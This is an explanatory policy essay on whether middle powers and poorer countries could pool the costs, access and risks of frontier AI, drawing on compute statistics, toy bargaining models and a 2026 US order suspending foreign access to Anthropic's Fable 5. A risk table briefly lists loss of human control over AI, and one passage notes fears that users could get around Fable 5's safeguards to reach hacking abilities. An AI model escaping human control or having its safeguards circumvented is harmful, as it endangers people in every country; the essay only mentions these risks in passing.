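# How countries with unequal AI capabilities could share the risks and benefits of frontier AI

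## What would countries pool, and how unequal are they?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, but people use them almost everywhere, and the harm they cause can easily cross borders. Many proposals therefore call for states to share the costs, use, losses or policing of frontier AI through common institutions. Some would include only middle powers, which have substantial wealth, talent or industry but no developer able to match the leading American and Chinese companies. Others would also include poor countries, or the United States and China themselves.

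Compute is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to train a model, which means using huge quantities of data to adjust its internal numbers (parameters), and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The usual alternative is an API, a connection to the developer's own servers, which the developer can price, limit or switch off. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 45 were released through an API, and weights free for any use were the next most common form of release. Running an open-weight model still requires chips. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck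 in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports that Juspay, a payments company in Bengaluru, does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on hardware it controls, and that its chief operating officer still complained of having too few processors.

### Pooling and its neighbours

Pooling is an agreement between states to share costs, access, losses or decisions in agreed proportions. For example, members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pay proportional contributions and share the use of its machines.

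Aid differs from pooling because it runs one way and the donor can stop giving. In trade, a customer gets what it pays for and has no claim on the seller once the contract ends. Common regulation binds several states to the same rule, but each state pays for its own compliance and bears its own losses, even if it followed the rule.

Benefit sharing is harder to classify. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term for efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social gains. It sorts these efforts into sharing resources such as compute and data, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing money, such as part of a company's profits or of the tax on them. Any of these could be aid or pooling. If Washington supplies cheap computing to a friendly government to keep China out, that is aid with a foreign-policy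 purpose. It becomes pooling when the recipient also contributes something and holds an entitlement that the supplier cannot withdraw at will. The entitlement matters because a powerful state could use the benefit to press a weaker one into policies against its interests. The paper counts such coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing.

### Four things states could put in common

The cost of building a model is the most obvious candidate for pooling. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, points out that training costs, unlike running costs, do not rise with the number of users. It estimates that the leading training run of 2025, for Grok 4 from the American company xAI, cost about $480 million in hardware and electricity, excluding salaries. Ten countries that each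 trained such a model would pay that sum ten times over for much the same thing. If they trained one together, they would pay it once, plus the cost of coordination.

What they would then own is a club good: something members can share at little extra cost and from which they can shut others out. A model that only the members' ministries and firms can log in to is an example. (The "little extra cost" applies to the model. Every additional user still needs chips to run it on, and no amount of pooling makes those free.)

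States can also pool access without building anything, by buying together or reserving capacity for one another. How much a state would give for this depends on its outside option, which is what it can expect if it stays out of the agreement. A state with a better outside option gains less by joining. For example, a government that declines to join a purchasing group could still download an open-weight model and rent chips to run it, though it would be working some months behind the frontier.

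Compensation for losses works like insurance: members pay into a fund, and those who suffer harm draw from it. This works well when losses come at different times, but badly under correlated risk, where losses tend to hit many members at once. Suppose a fault in one popular model halts the tax offices of all twenty members on the same morning. They would all claim together, with no unaffected members to cover the losses. Insurance also brings moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others will bear part of the loss. For example, a health ministry might put off repairing its servers because the fund would cover a breach.

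Finally, countries could pool the work of prevention, such as testing models before release, tracking incidents and warning others. Much of this work is a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit whether or not they paid, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. If a testing institute finds a dangerous flaw and the developer holds the model back, countries that never contributed to the institute get the same protection as those that did, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

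These four purposes call for different members. Building a joint model requires rich countries, while an insurance fund requires countries that don't suffer losses at the same time. Prevention does little unless it includes the countries where companies build the systems, mainly the United States and China.

### Who holds the means to build

Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States controls approximately 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Their source is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, but its finding is narrower. As of May 2025, GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) in the United States provided about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and those in China provided 15%. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, similarly gives the United States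 and China around 90% of supercomputing capacity.

That estimate comes from a database of individual clusters that is far from complete. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, cautions that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. The chip counts that Abecassis and colleagues took from Epoch in October 2025 are 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7, or about 1.4 million in all. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. Even allowing for the countries missing from the blueprint's chart and for some difference in dates, the estimated split between countries is based on perhaps a tenth of the world's chips.

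Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has since used another method, estimating national shares from customs records and data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By this estimate, the two countries together hold about 82%, so the 90% claim is too high. China's share is less certain because of smuggling. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

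The American share is also growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that is a weak source except for the Epoch numbers it relays, puts the US at 60 to 63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. An explainer from ABP Live, a Hindi news outlet, cites the same 78% and puts India's share of world compute at 1.6%. So the blueprint is right that the leaders are far ahead of everyone else, but treating the two leaders as a pair is less helpful, because one has about seven times the compute of the other.

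The location of AI compute is a poor guide to who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the cluster data, notes that customers can use many of the systems remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates how much compute exists from who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre outside Frankfurt counts towards Germany's total by location even if Microsoft owns every chip in it, so middle powers that add up the machines on their soil will overestimate what they could contribute to a pool.

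Counts of models go out of date quickly. ECFR's figures for 2024 are 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China and 13 from everywhere else. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Small differences are not meaningful, because Epoch's staff choose the models by hand and a model whose authors work in two countries can count for both. Counts also give a small research model the same weight as a very large one. When models are weighted by training compute, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's data in August 2026.

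China gets strong results from its smaller stock of chips. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces that figure to scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. Preference votes are a subjective measure, though, and Heffernan also mentions a joint American and British assessment in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest American systems in cyber capabilities.

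The measured gap in capital depends heavily on which spending one counts. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, but these figures exclude China's large state funding. Big technology companies' spending plans probably give a fairer comparison. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of roughly $764 billion for the American firms and $102 billion for the Chinese firms, a ratio of between 7 and 8 to 1.

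Researchers are the most widely spread resource, though less so than one popular statistic implies. Abecassis and colleagues say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They took the top hundred names under "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025 and counted anyone with either tie, so a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California would count. The figure covers people other countries might hope to attract, but it doesn't measure how many would come.

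Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI talent per head. The United States and China are far less dominant in published research than in compute. China produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.6%, according to The News International's report on the same survey. Middle powers that pooled their resources would contribute people and money more readily than chips.

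### Exposure follows a different map

Frontier AI can affect employment even in countries that do not build it. Dennis and colleagues note that today's systems raise productivity in software-intensive work and help much less with manual work. If so, the jobs exposed are mostly desk jobs, which are plentiful in every rich economy. Britain and Japan play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing, but like the United States, they have many office workers who write reports and process claims. This is an inference from the kind of task, not an estimate of how many of those workers would lose their jobs. Rich countries differ more in their share of the proceeds than in their exposure to job losses. Abecassis and colleagues fear that if profits accumulate in the countries that control the models, other governments will have to support displaced workers with strained safety nets.

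Poor countries have fewer such jobs to lose and are more at risk of missing out on AI's benefits. People without computers, reliable internet or mobile coverage will gain less from AI, even as it improves. Dennis and colleagues cite economic analyses from 2021 and 2023 in which AI benefits high-income countries more, or sooner, and widens income gaps. Those analyses predate the systems now in use, and the economists Dennis and colleagues cite disagree about how much AI will affect growth. Some expect a modest boost, while others think governments should prepare for far-reaching automation within a decade. On the other hand, software spreads more easily than machinery and the leading chatbots are already available in most countries, so much of the sharing may happen through markets without intervention.

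India shows why hardware alone is a bad measure of readiness. Kawale and Srivastav found investors and founders there who wait three or four months for chips they can afford. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published two days later by the American research firm Rhodium Group, described a data-centre boom fed by a 20-year tax holiday, and domestic compute that is severely underused despite subsidised rates. Both accounts can be true, since capacity somewhere in the country doesn't help a robotics firm that needs a particular card this month. Founders with a product to launch are also not neutral judges of whether chips are scarce. But Rhodium's account gives a government reason to hesitate before spending its whole contribution to a pool on more processors.

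A country can be highly capable in AI and still be heavily exposed to disruptions in chip supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so an interruption there would affect all countries that use them. Epoch's researchers traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a break in trade between blocs. They estimate that China, the world's second AI power after the United States, is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, which could happen without either country choosing them.

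Dependence on foreign AI is another risk, and it grows with use. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between relying on foreign systems, which the supplier could degrade or cut off, and holding back, which risks falling behind. They add that a private firm can change suppliers when a dependency becomes a problem, but a citizen cannot opt out of the tax office or the public health service. By that logic, the countries with the most to fear from a sudden cut-off are the wealthy, heavily digitised ones that have adopted AI fastest without building their own, while the poorest countries rely on it much less.

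The table below extends this reasoning to five risks. Its entries are judgements based on how each harm comes about, not on measured losses.

| Risk | Countries most exposed | Do losses strike many countries together? | Does the country that causes the risk also bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Economies with much desk work, above all those whose AI suppliers sit abroad | Partly. The same model reaches many markets at once, but firms adopt it at different speeds | Partly. It loses jobs too, but keeps the profits and the tax on them |
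| Cyberattack | Countries with highly digitised services and weak defences | Partly. Separate attacks come at different times, while a flaw in common software hits everyone together | Partly. Its own networks are targets, though the attacker may sit in a third country |
| Loss of access | Heavy users with one foreign supplier and little compute of their own | Yes among customers of one supplier, much less beyond them | Hardly. It gives up some sales |
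| Concentrated power | States that can neither build frontier AI nor do without it | Yes. Dependent states lose bargaining power together | No, as a state it gains leverage, though its citizens may lose out to a few companies |
| Loss of human control over AI | Every country, whatever it built or used | Yes, and completely in the worst case | Yes, but only its own part of a worldwide loss |

Two of these risks have recent examples. The Medicare breach in Australia, a country with no frontier developer, was a cyberattack, and the loss of access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in June 2026 was a cut-off. Cyberattacks are better suited to an insurance fund because most hit one victim at a time. A cut-off hits every customer of the same supplier on the same day, so a fund whose members all buy from that supplier would fail when they needed it.

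Loss of human control differs from the other risks because the country that hosts the developer cannot escape the harm. That country may still be too careless if its government weighs the profits and power from moving first against the danger to its own citizens alone. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so a US government that did this would ignore the danger to the other 96%.

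## When does a state gain more from pooling than from acting alone?

A state will join a pool only if it expects to gain at least as much from joining as from staying out, however much the group as a whole would gain. Economists call this condition, which must hold for every member, the participation constraint. Two examples with invented numbers, one about sharing a cost and one about sharing a gamble, help show when a pool can meet it.

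### Sharing the cost of one system

Suppose three states could all use an AI system that costs 100 to build. Access is worth 120 to A, a large rich country, 60 to B, a middle power, and 20 to C, a small poor one. Acting alone, A would build the system and net 20. Access is worth only 80 to B and C combined, so the system wouldn't be worth building for them. If all three share one system, it is worth 200 in total and still costs 100, so they net 100 together, five times what A would net alone.

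Whether all three states join depends on how they split the cost. With equal shares, each state pays 33.3, which is more than access is worth to C, so C leaves. A and B then pay 50 each, and B's net gain falls from 26.7 to 10. B would do better to cover C's whole shortfall of 13.3 than to let C leave. A payment that makes joining worthwhile for another state is called a side payment.

If A, B and C pay 60, 30 and 10, in proportion to what access is worth to each, their net gains are also 60, 30 and 10. All three do better than they would alone, and no two of them could gain by dropping the third. A and B, for example, would net 80 between them without C, compared with 90 with it. Many other splits would also work, which leaves the three a lot to bargain over. B would pay up to 60, C up to 20 and A up to 100.

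In real AI projects, the members must keep agreeing to pay, because a frontier model needs replacing within a year or so. Governments also don't know how much the others value access, so if shares follow declared value, B can claim that access is worth only 20 to it and cut its bill from 30 to 12.5. More seriously, A may value the system partly because B and C lack it. When sharing reduces the system's value to A by more than the 80 that B and C gain, the three together do better if A keeps the system to itself.

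### When the leader can sell instead

A can also profit from B and C without a pool, by building the system alone and charging them the full value of access, 60 for B and 20 for C. A then nets 100, while B and C net nothing because they pay exactly what access is worth to them. The total gain is the same as in the pool, but A takes all of it. Since A would net 40 less in the pool with shares of 60, 30 and 10, a pool must offer A something that sales do not in order to attract it.

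One possible gain from pooling is secure access. Suppose B would pay only 40, and C only 15, for access that A could withdraw in a crisis. A's profit from selling then falls to 75. A pool that guarantees access restores its full value to B and C, which gives the three states 25 more to share. If A pays 40, B 48 and C 12, they net 80, 12 and 8, and each does better than under the sales arrangement. This works only if A can bind itself, because B and C will keep discounting the access if they don't believe the guarantee.

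Competition also limits what A can charge. If B can run a decent open-weight model, it will pay A or a pool only for the added quality over that model.

So far B and C have lost nothing by staying out. Suppose that A's solo project could cause an accident or help an attacker, with an expected harm (its probability times its size) of 15 to B and 5 to C. A bears none of this harm and builds anyway. If B and C buy access at full value, they end up at −15 and −5 instead of zero. A pool whose joint precautions removed the danger would therefore be worth up to 75 to B and 25 to C, together enough to pay for the whole system. A could contribute 10, B 68 and C 22, and each would be better off than under sales.

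| Arrangement | A nets | B nets | C nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builds alone and shares nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pool with equal cost shares | 86.7 | 26.7 | −13.3 | 100 |
| Pool with shares of 60, 30 and 10 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| A builds alone and sells at full value | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A sells, and its project endangers B and C | 100 | −15 | −5 | 80 |
| Pool that removes the danger, with shares of 10, 68 and 22 | 110 | −8 | −2 | 100 |

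B and C join the last pool willingly, but both are worse off than if nobody had built the system. A does better than in any other row because the others fear its project. A state could exploit this by appearing more reckless than it is. Meeting the participation constraint means that a state will sign, which is a much weaker standard than fairness. The example also assumes that the precautions are free. If they cost 20 or more, the pool has no advantage over sales.

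### Agreeing before anyone knows the winner

Pooling can also benefit states when the only uncertainty is which of them will come out ahead. Suppose one of three states, A, B or C, will win an AI lead worth 100 and the other two will get nothing. All three agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, B 30% and C 10%. Each state values wealth by its square root, so each extra unit matters less as its wealth grows. This makes the states risk-averse, meaning they would accept a smaller certain sum in place of a gamble with a higher average payoff.

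The square root of 100 is 10, so A's gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to it. A certain payment of 36 is worth the same, because the square root of 36 is 6. By the same calculation, B's gamble is equivalent to a certain payment of 9, and C's to a certain payment of 1. These payments add up to only 46, although the prize is 100. If the states agree beforehand to split the prize 60, 30 and 10 whoever wins, each gets its average winnings without the risk, and all three are better off.

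The states can no longer strike a bargain once everyone knows the winner. If A wins, it gets 100 without an agreement, and B and C have nothing to offer in return for a share. The gain from agreeing shrinks even before that. If news raises A's chance to 95% and leaves B with 4% and C with 1%, the gain falls from 54 to under 10, and A will want at least 90 of the prize.

States can also fail to reach a deal because they overestimate their chances of winning. If A believes that its odds are 90%, it won't accept less than 81. If B believes that its odds are 60%, it won't accept less than 36. Together they demand at least 117 out of 100, before counting C's share. A deal is still possible with some overconfidence. If A put its chances at 70%, B at 50% and C at 10%, their odds would add up to 130%, but they would need only 75 between them. However, the governments that invest heavily in AI are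 likely to be the ones that think they can win.

Even a deal that suits every state beforehand still has to hold once the result is known. A court can hold a firm to a contract, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization points out in its account of environmental treaties that no third party can enforce an agreement between states. An injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but the offender doesn't have to defend itself there or accept the punishment. So nobody could force the winner to hand over the 40 or more that it would owe under the 60, 30 and 10 split.

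Some bargains made under uncertainty are more likely to hold. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study cases where two identical countries each hope that the other will pay for a common benefit. In one of their games, paying costs 2. If one country pays, it nets 1 and the other nets 3. If both pay, each nets 2, and if neither pays, they get nothing. If each country independently pays half the time, they average 1.5 each, because a quarter of the time neither pays. If they agree in advance to let a coin toss decide who pays, each can expect 2. The loser of the toss will still pay, because refusing would leave it with nothing instead of 1, whereas the winner of an AI race has no such reason to pay what it promised.

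Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds the same difficulty in how treaties that cap AI development might end. He expects reputation to be the main thing holding the great powers to their promises unless the signatories can shut down one another's chips. He also thinks that states will want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits could change quickly, and he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. That may suit a cap on development, but in an agreement to share the gains from AI, it would let a member that expected to win the race leave before it had to share anything.

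### Are states risk-averse about AI?

The whole gain in the prize example comes from risk aversion, and it is far from obvious that governments are risk-averse about AI. If A is a rich country that starts with wealth of 1,000, the same square-root rule makes its 60% chance of winning 100 worth about 59.4 for certain. It would give up only 0.6 to avoid the gamble, instead of 24. The insurance argument is therefore strong only if the stakes are very large compared with what a country already has. People disagree about whether they are, because some expect AI to transform economies or decide wars and others expect a modest boost to growth.

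Some states might even prefer to gamble. In a military rivalry, second place may be worth little, and a government might care more about moving from 60 to 100 than from 20 to 60. If each state valued wealth by its square rather than its square root, A would demand 77 for certain, B 55 and C 32. These add up to more than 160, so no split could satisfy all three. Some prizes also can't be divided at all, and military superiority is probably one of them.

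A better reason to agree early is arguably that racing could destroy the prize. Suppose that competition adds a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The gambles are then worth 48, 24 and 8 on average, so even states that don't mind risk would gain by stopping the race and sharing 60, 30 and 10. They would still need to agree on the odds and trust one another to pay. Most of the winnings would also belong to companies, so a government could promise only what it could tax or regulate.

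## Why would a country without frontier AI join, and what are its alternatives?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter forbidding it to let any foreign national use its two most capable models without US permission. The models were Fable 5, released to the public only a few days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to far fewer customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

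Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) describes a cut-off of non-US users only, which is all the order required but less than what Anthropic shut down. Anthropic's older models kept working.

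The government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos. Amazon had warned it of this, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department eased some of the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted both controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after Fable 5 users had gone without the model for about 19 days. In return, the company agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland). Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted group of American organisations, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House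 Talks* (2026) from News Anyway, a minor outlet relaying the trade press.

The case shows that one government can end access to a leading model within hours and without notice, and that a contract with the developer does not prevent this. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how the European Union had to negotiate with the White House after its cybersecurity agency lost access.

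The Fable 5 cut-off doesn't show that Washington was trying to coerce its allies. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that officials had a domestic security worry, used the quickest legal tool and gave the allies no serious thought. That should still worry allies, because good relations can't protect a country from a decision in which nobody considered it. The case also provides little evidence of how much harm a long cut-off would do, since customers could fall back on slightly older models and few could have come to rely on Fable 5 within days. Respublica, a Lithuanian outlet, asks what would have happened if European companies had already spent months building critical systems on it.

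The United States had restricted allies' access before. In January 2025 the Biden administration limited exports of AI chips to most EU countries, a policy President Trump later withdrew. Such measures have been short-lived so far, but they have come from two very different administrations. Governments therefore have good reason to place less value on access they don't control, as B and C did in the invented example above.

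### Five alternatives to pooling

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialising, aligning with a leader, sharing with other countries (called "pooling" in this reference), and hedging. A country could also rely on open-weight models or try to build a frontier system alone.

Aligning with one leader is the quickest alternative. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. It offered capital, energy and a useful location, and got infrastructure and advanced models in return. An aligned country avoids most of the cost of developing its own systems, but it may have to adopt the leader's standards and do without the rival's technology. It is also exposed if the leader's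 government changes its mind. Besch and Varma, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think that technological dependence may overtake security as Washington's greatest leverage over Europe. Chatham House advises countries to get access guarantees in writing. These would probably help more against a careless order restricting access than a deliberate one, since no court could make the leader comply.

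A country that hedges uses several suppliers so that it can switch between them. Japan uses American chips and cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and invests in Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging requires engineers who can make different systems work together, and purchasing rules that stop any one supplier from locking the state in. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries like Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise and face no immediate threat that would push them to seek a protector. Hedging reduces the harm from losing any one supplier, but it can make all of them suspicious.

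Specialising means becoming hard to replace in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Such a position is hard to create because a government has to guess years ahead what will be scarce, concentrate its money there and keep foreign buyers from acquiring the resulting companies. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss.

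ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, written before the June order, urges the EU to use this kind of position as leverage. Europe could trade lithography machines for computing power, or make access to its factories conditional on security benefits. Brookings disagrees, arguing that using supplies from Europe, Japan and South Korea to apply pressure would invite the confrontation those countries want to avoid. American rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so Europe can't always sell the machines it withholds to another buyer. ECFR acknowledges that the Netherlands would bear the cost of withholding them. The other EU members would gain from the threat, so they might have to compensate the Dutch.

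Open-weight models are much cheaper to adopt. Once a government has downloaded one, nobody can withdraw it, so an order like the one in June would not affect its users. These models lag the frontier by some months. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz expected that a Chinese open-weight model could do most of what he used American models for, with more manual checking, and estimated that it was five or six months behind Fable 5. That is one user's impression, mainly from writing software. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, Küsters argues that Europe should invest in credible alternatives of this kind instead of unrealistic plans for self-sufficiency. Countries that rely on open-weight models still need chips, and they depend on developers, many of them Chinese, continuing to release their best models openly.

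Building frontier AI alone is the most expensive option, and it protects a country less than it seems to. Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The EU's programme for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even a successful national project would need American permission for its hardware. Governments can also hurt themselves by shutting out foreign suppliers too soon. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* warns that a proposed EU law on public purchasing could cut Europe off from the best American AI in its most sensitive public work.

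The table's entries are judgements about how each strategy would fare if Washington blocked foreign use of its best models, or if it instead stopped selling new AI chips abroad.

| Strategy | Washington blocks its best models | Washington blocks new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Align with the United States | Loses them and may have no replacement ready | Cannot expand, and has no second supplier |
| Hedge | Switches to somewhat weaker models | Can turn to Chinese chips for part of its needs, if China has any to spare |
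| Specialise | Loses them, but has something to bargain with | Cannot expand, but has something to bargain with |
| Rely on open-weight models | Carries on as before | Keeps its models but struggles to serve more users |
| Build alone | Keeps its own model | Struggles to train the next one |

A chip embargo would hurt a country whichever of the five strategies it chose. It would also hurt most pools, unless they included a country that makes the chips or an essential part of them.

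How much exposure a country should accept depends partly on how much it matters to have the very best model. Leicht argues that if frontier systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and Washington remains this volatile, a country needs a frontier model of its own. He dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". He also thinks no single country could pay for one, so his argument implies that countries would have to pool their resources, and he expects such a pool to begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. But he isn't sure of the premises, and he still thinks the best chance is to negotiate access deals and make the United States depend on its allies.

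Brookings is less worried about reaching the frontier because near-frontier Chinese models are almost free, which weakens the case for paying to build another general-purpose one. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool the things that need scale and concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where control matters more than price. Chatham House takes no position on how powerful AI will become and tailors its advice to what each country already has. The June order is good evidence for Leicht's view of Washington, but much weaker evidence that being a few months behind would be disastrous.

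### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan has hedged more openly than almost any other country. On 25 June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later it became one of 29 founders of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* calls it the only state in both. This may be wrong, because The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists Qatar as a WAICO founder, and a Chinese-language report from the news agency Kazinform, *哈萨克斯坦成为地区首个正式加入Pax Silica国际倡议的国家*, lists Qatar as a Pax Silica member.

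Kazakhstan gets chips from American companies, and the two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. China provides investment, which local officials put at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, and the Chinese company 01.AI is helping with another national model. Kazakhstan's AI minister told The Astana Times that countries now also compete to shape the international rules on AI, and a founding seat in WAICO gives Kazakhstan a chance to do so.

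Kazakhstan has diversified its AI models and diplomatic ties much more than its hardware. RUSI reports that both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and that the first was late because it had to wait for an American export licence. Kazakhstan also plans a $10 billion complex of data centres with 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's newest. A seat in Shanghai would be little help if Washington stopped granting licences.

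Washington may yet force Kazakhstan to choose between the US and Chinese AI alliances. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that Pax Silica might be incompatible with membership of rival groups. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter was still unsent in early November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece by Allen Alekeyev. But The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* reports that the State Department has said much the same in public. Kazakhstan has benefited from both sides and has not yet faced consequences for it, so it is too early to call the hedge a success. It will work only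 as long as both sides would rather share Kazakhstan as a partner than lose it.

### What poorer countries can bring

Kazakhstan has oil, minerals and enough money to order supercomputers. Many countries have much less, and the coalitions that Leicht and Brookings propose would start with rich members. But Brookings suggests giving members rights in line with their contributions, and it counts energy, data and market access as well as money, so a poor country could contribute those instead.

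Energy and minerals are the easiest to value. Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), a press release, lists both among the country's advantages, along with its position between Europe and Asia. Indonesia, another WAICO member, has nickel and copper. But a buyer can pay the market price for these goods without giving the seller any say in a pool. They bring influence only when supplies are scarce or the buyer wants to keep a rival out. A government should also be careful about promising a foreign data centre electricity that its own households need.

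Data could be worth more to a pool than its market price. For example, recordings of a language that current models handle badly could make a shared system useful to millions more people. However, data is easy to copy, so a country that hands it over before securing its rights can no longer bargain by withholding it. Brookings describes a way around this for competing factories, which can train a shared model while the raw data stays on site. Health ministries could perhaps do the same with patient records. Customers are harder to use as leverage because a single poor country has few who can pay, though a group of countries buying together would have more leverage.

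A poor state has the same single vote in the UN General Assembly as a rich one, and a body that claims to make rules for the world looks more legitimate if poor states have chosen to join it. China's spending suggests that it values their support, though it may also just want contracts for its companies. AidData, a research lab cited by the Korea Times, has found Chinese official grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, including Nigeria, Zambia and Bangladesh. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out that Beijing has to court such countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. That gives undecided states some bargaining power, which they would lose if they had to commit to one side for good.

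A deal can easily go ahead without any one poor country, so most would get better terms by negotiating as a group. Their alternatives to joining are also worse than a middle power's. An open-weight model is free to download, but a country with few chips, unreliable electricity and hardly any engineers can't do much with it.

### Does joining protect sovereignty?

Chatham House argues that when countries act together, each is harder to isolate or coerce. One objection is that a member would replace its dependence on a foreign supplier with dependence on the pool, or on whoever dominates it.

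The objection is strongest when the supplier also leads the group. Japan and South Korea already belonged to Pax Silica in June 2026, and the order made no exception for their citizens. The EU joined on 23 June and Kazakhstan on 25 June, while the ban was in force. If the State Department's draft became policy, membership would also restrict what else a country could join. Brookings notes that the draft does not mention China and is worded broadly enough to cover an independent project among US allies. Joining could then leave a country with weaker alternatives and still no guarantee of access.

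A pool without the United States would avoid that problem, but size alone wouldn't guarantee access. The EU has 27 members and still had to ask the White House for access. Buying access jointly wouldn't have helped either, because the order overrode Anthropic's commitments to all its customers. A model that the members owned, or an open-weight model running on their own chips, would have stayed available.

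But if those chips were all in France, then France, rather than the United States, could cut off Portugal's access. Portugal might well accept this, since it has a vote in EU decisions and none in American ones, but it would still be dependent. Members would be safer if each held its own copy of the model and could keep using it after leaving the pool or after the pool broke up. A copy would be almost useless to a poor country without chips. Such a country would need a guaranteed share of computing time on other members' machines, and some assurance that they would honour the guarantee in a crisis.

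## Why would a country that leads in AI share with others?

The country that leads in AI has better alternatives to joining a pool than any other country, because it can build alone, sell access and keep control. It has little reason to join unless other countries have something it can't buy.

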